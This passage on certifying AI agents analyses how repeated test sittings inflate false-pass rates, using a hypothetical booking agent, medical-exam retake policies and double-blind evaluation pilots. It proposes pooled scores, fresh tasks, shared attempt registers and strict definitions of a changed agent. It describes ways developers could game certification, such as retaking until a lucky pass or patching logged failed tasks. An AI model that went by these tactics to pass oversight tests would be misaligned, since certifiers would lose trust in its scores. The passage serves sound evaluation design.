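If an agent hasn't changed between attempts, every attempt measures the same success rate, so the natural remedy is to combine the results. Suppose the booking agent scores 85, 84, 87 and 86 out of 100, then passes with 90. Its certificate would suggest a success rate of at least 90%, but across all five attempts it has completed 432 of 500 tasks, or 86.4%.

The certifier could instead require an average of 90% over all the sittings so far. An agent that scored 89% the first time would then need 91% the second, while one that scored 83% would need 97%. McManus and Ludka similarly propose that a doctor who fails an exam badly should have to do better later than one who barely fails.

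| Rule for the 100-task booking test | 85% agent passes | 95% agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| One sitting, mark of 90 | 9.9% | 98.9% |
| Up to five sittings, mark of 90 each time | 40.8% | almost 100% |
| Up to five sittings, mark rising from 91 to 95 | 9.8% | almost 100% |
| Up to five sittings, total of 90% so far | about 11% | almost 100% |
| All five sittings compulsory, total of 450 out of 500 | 0.07% | almost 100% |

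Adding up the scores removes most of the benefit of retakes for the 85% agent. Its chance of passing is still slightly higher than with one sitting, because the developer stops as soon as the total reaches 90%. If all five sittings are compulsory, a lucky start no longer ends the test, and the agent has almost no chance of passing. However, every good agent that would have passed the first time then has to do 400 extra tasks.

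This rule is unfair to an agent that has really improved. If the first version scored 70, the second would need 110 out of 100 to pass. Adding up scores therefore suits retakes by an unchanged agent, but a changed agent needs a different rule.

*Second-chance Testing Course Policies and Student Behavior*, by Herman, Varghese and Zilles, describes university courses that compromise by letting students retake an exam but still counting the first score for at least a third of the exam grade. A student who has learned the material can recover most of the lost marks, but a poor first score still lowers the grade.

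### Limits, fees and delays

Many examinations limit the number of attempts. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has allowed four attempts per part since July 2021. Its governing committee wanted to protect the integrity of the exam and to match the limits that most state medical boards already imposed. It also saw figures showing that people who needed more than four attempts rarely got a license.

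McManus and Ludka object that a limit on sittings has no rational basis. Luck matters before the fifth sitting, and most people who pass a retake do so at the second or third, where a limit of four has no effect. With a false-pass rate of 5%, a weak candidate still has a 19% chance of passing within four sittings. This is a good argument against relying on a limit alone. But a limit is rational when the certifier uses it to work out the largest total risk of a false pass and sets the mark accordingly, as with the 408-task sittings.

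Retakes also affect how well candidates prepare. Bertola (2024), in *Retake opportunities, pass probabilities and preparation for exams*, models students who weigh the work of studying against the reward for passing. In one example, a strong student with only one attempt studies enough to have a 95.6% chance of passing. With two attempts and no chance to study in between, the student prepares for only an 84% chance at each. With five, the student prepares for a 58% chance at each but has a 98.7% chance of passing at least once, so the overall pass rate rises even though the student is less prepared.

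If students can study between sittings, they make early attempts with little preparation. With five sittings, by the time a strong student passes, their preparation gives them, on average, only a 46% chance of passing any one sitting. This figure comes from a model with assumed costs and rewards, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Evidence from real courses is mixed, and the details of the retake rule seem to matter more than whether a retake exists. Herman and colleagues report that whenever an instructor let a second exam fully replace the first, a noticeable share of students skipped the first or prepared poorly. Instructors could keep offering retakes under rules that gave the first exam some weight or capped the second score at 90%. In one course, the average first-exam score was 75.0 in each of the two semesters before a second exam became available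 and 75.1 in the semester after.

A developer with free retakes has the same incentive to submit a half-finished agent and see whether it passes. Bertola suggests making each sitting more burdensome and publishing results later. In the model, the strong student's chance of passing the first of five sittings roughly doubled, from about 20% to 40%, when each sitting took the equivalent of three days' effort instead of one. Only a substantial fee would have this effect on a large AI company, and it might keep small developers out. Delaying results slows down large and small developers alike and gives them a reason to test an agent thoroughly before submitting it.

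### Retaking the same tasks

The formula 1 − (1 − a)^m assumes that sittings are independent. Sittings on the same tasks are not, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of passing at least once.

An unchanged agent tends to fail the same tasks again. In the extreme case, it always completes the same 85 of the 100 booking tasks and fails the other 15, so it would score 85 at every sitting and never pass. If the certifier instead drew 100 new tasks each time from a pool in which the agent always completes the same 85% of tasks, its chance of passing would be 9.9% at every sitting.

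People also repeat their mistakes. *Repeat testing effects on credentialing exams* (2015) looked at questions that candidates had answered wrongly and then saw again. In 68% of cases they chose the same wrong answer, which suggests that they had learned something false rather than guessed.

But familiar tasks can also make a retake easier. Rosenfeld, Tannenbaum and Wesley (1995), in *Policy Issues With Psychometric Implications*, summarize an analysis of 40 studies of practice tests. After one practice test, scores rose by 0.42 standard deviations on an identical test and 0.23 on a different test of the same kind. After seven practice tests, the gains were 1.89 on an identical test and 0.74 on a different one. Few if any of these studies covered licensing examinations. *Repeat testing effects on credentialing exams* did cover them, and found that people who got the same questions again gained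 no more than people who got new ones.

That result offers little reassurance about tests of agents, because a person forgets most questions and may never learn which answers were wrong, while a developer can log every task word for word. Suppose an agent scores 85 and its developer writes special instructions for five of the tasks it failed. The agent now scores 90 on the same test, but its success rate on other bookings may not have changed.

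Rosenfeld and colleagues recommend alternate versions of a test and longer waits between sittings. For agents, new tasks at every sitting are essential, and the certifier should keep the old ones secret if it plans to reuse them. New tasks make the sittings closer to independent, as the formula requires, but repeated attempts still give an advantage, so the certifier still has to raise the mark or count the failed sittings.

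### When a changed agent comes back

If any change to the scaffold counts as creating a new agent, a developer could reword one instruction after each failure and have every attempt treated as the first. But when a developer replaces a weak model with a much better one, the old model's score should not count against the new one forever.

Factories face a similar problem when they resubmit rejected goods. Suppose 5% of the parts in a large batch are defective, and a buyer accepts a batch if a random sample of 50 contains no more than one defective part. The batch has a 28% chance of being accepted. If the factory sends it back unchanged and the buyer draws a new sample each time, the chance of acceptance within three tries is 63%. If the factory first removes the defective parts, a new inspection is justified because the batch has changed. In drug laboratories, retesting an unchanged bad batch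 until one sample passes is known as testing into compliance.

With an agent, it is harder to tell whether a change has removed the fault. The arithmetic also applies when the versions differ. If a developer submits five different agents that each succeed at 85% of tasks, the chance that at least one passes the booking test is still 40.8%, even if each has a new name or uses a new model. The certifier should therefore keep one count of attempts across all versions of the product.

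The credit a revised agent deserves depends on how often revisions work. Suppose the first version has a true success rate of 85%, and a revision either raises it to 95% or does nothing. The table shows the chance that an agent that has just passed has a true success rate of 95%.

| Pass mark | Half of revisions work | One revision in 20 works |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 91% | 34% |
| 93 | 99% | 79% |
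| 95 | almost 100% | 95% |

If most revisions do nothing, a pass at the ordinary mark is more likely to come from luck than from improvement. Raising the mark to 95 would fix this, but an agent that had really improved would then fail 38% of the time. A longer test would screen out lucky passes while failing fewer improved agents.

A reasonable rule would let the certifier leave old scores out of the total after a real change to the agent, but still treat the next attempt as a retake, with a higher pass mark or a smaller share of the error budget. The developer could avoid this stricter standard by first showing the improvement on separate tasks, where the number of runs must be fixed in advance.

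The same definition of a change should also apply after the developer passes. If a new model is different enough for an earlier failure not to count, it is different enough to invalidate a certificate, because the certifier tested the old model. A company that calls every small edit a new agent to clear its failures would then have to recertify after every small edit once it passes, which gives it a reason to describe its changes honestly.

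### Who could keep the count?

Developers usually test an agent many times privately before submitting it. The certifier doesn't need to count those runs, provided that the official tasks are new to the developer. If the submitted agent has a true success rate of 85%, its chance of passing one sitting of the booking test is 9.9%, whether the developer tested it twice or 2,000 times beforehand. The certifier therefore needs to record only official sittings, which is much easier than tracking attempts on a public leaderboard with fixed tasks, where private runs matter too.

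When a certifier runs the test itself, it is the obvious choice to keep the register of attempts. If several certifiers offer the same certificate, they need to share the register. Otherwise, a developer allowed three sittings with each of two certifiers could take six, which would raise the chance of a false pass from 5% for one sitting to 26% across all six.

The technology for such tests already exists. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a Google project with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and other organizations. The tests ran in a secure computing environment where the evaluators could not see the weights of Google's model and Google could not see the test questions. Keeping the questions from the developer solves the problem of familiar tasks, as long as the questions do not leak. Isaac and colleagues do not mention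 a limit on attempts, and without one a developer could keep trying until it passed by luck, even if the questions stayed secret.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes software that handled the submission, approval and execution of each evaluation. A system that has to approve every attempt could also number the attempts. It could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the submitted model and scaffold, which would show whether an agent had changed, though not whether the change mattered.

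The EU AI Act's testing requirement does not specify the number of attempts, so a standard that implements it would have to specify that number and the pass mark for each attempt.

The register must include sittings that the developer abandons. Otherwise, a developer could withdraw an agent once it could no longer pass, then start again with a clean record. The medical licensing examination counts incomplete attempts towards its limit of four, according to ECFMG's *2022 Information Booklet*. For agents, it is reasonable not to count a sitting if the test equipment fails before the agent starts work. Once the agent has started, the certifier should cancel a sitting only if it has evidence that its own equipment was at fault.

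Finally, the buyer should be able to see how many attempts were made. Bertola notes that transcripts from Italian universities leave out failed attempts, so an employer can only guess at them from how long a student took to graduate. A certificate for the booking agent could state that the first version scored 86 and 88, and that the second version passed on the product's third attempt with 94 out of 100 new tasks, against a pass mark of 93.
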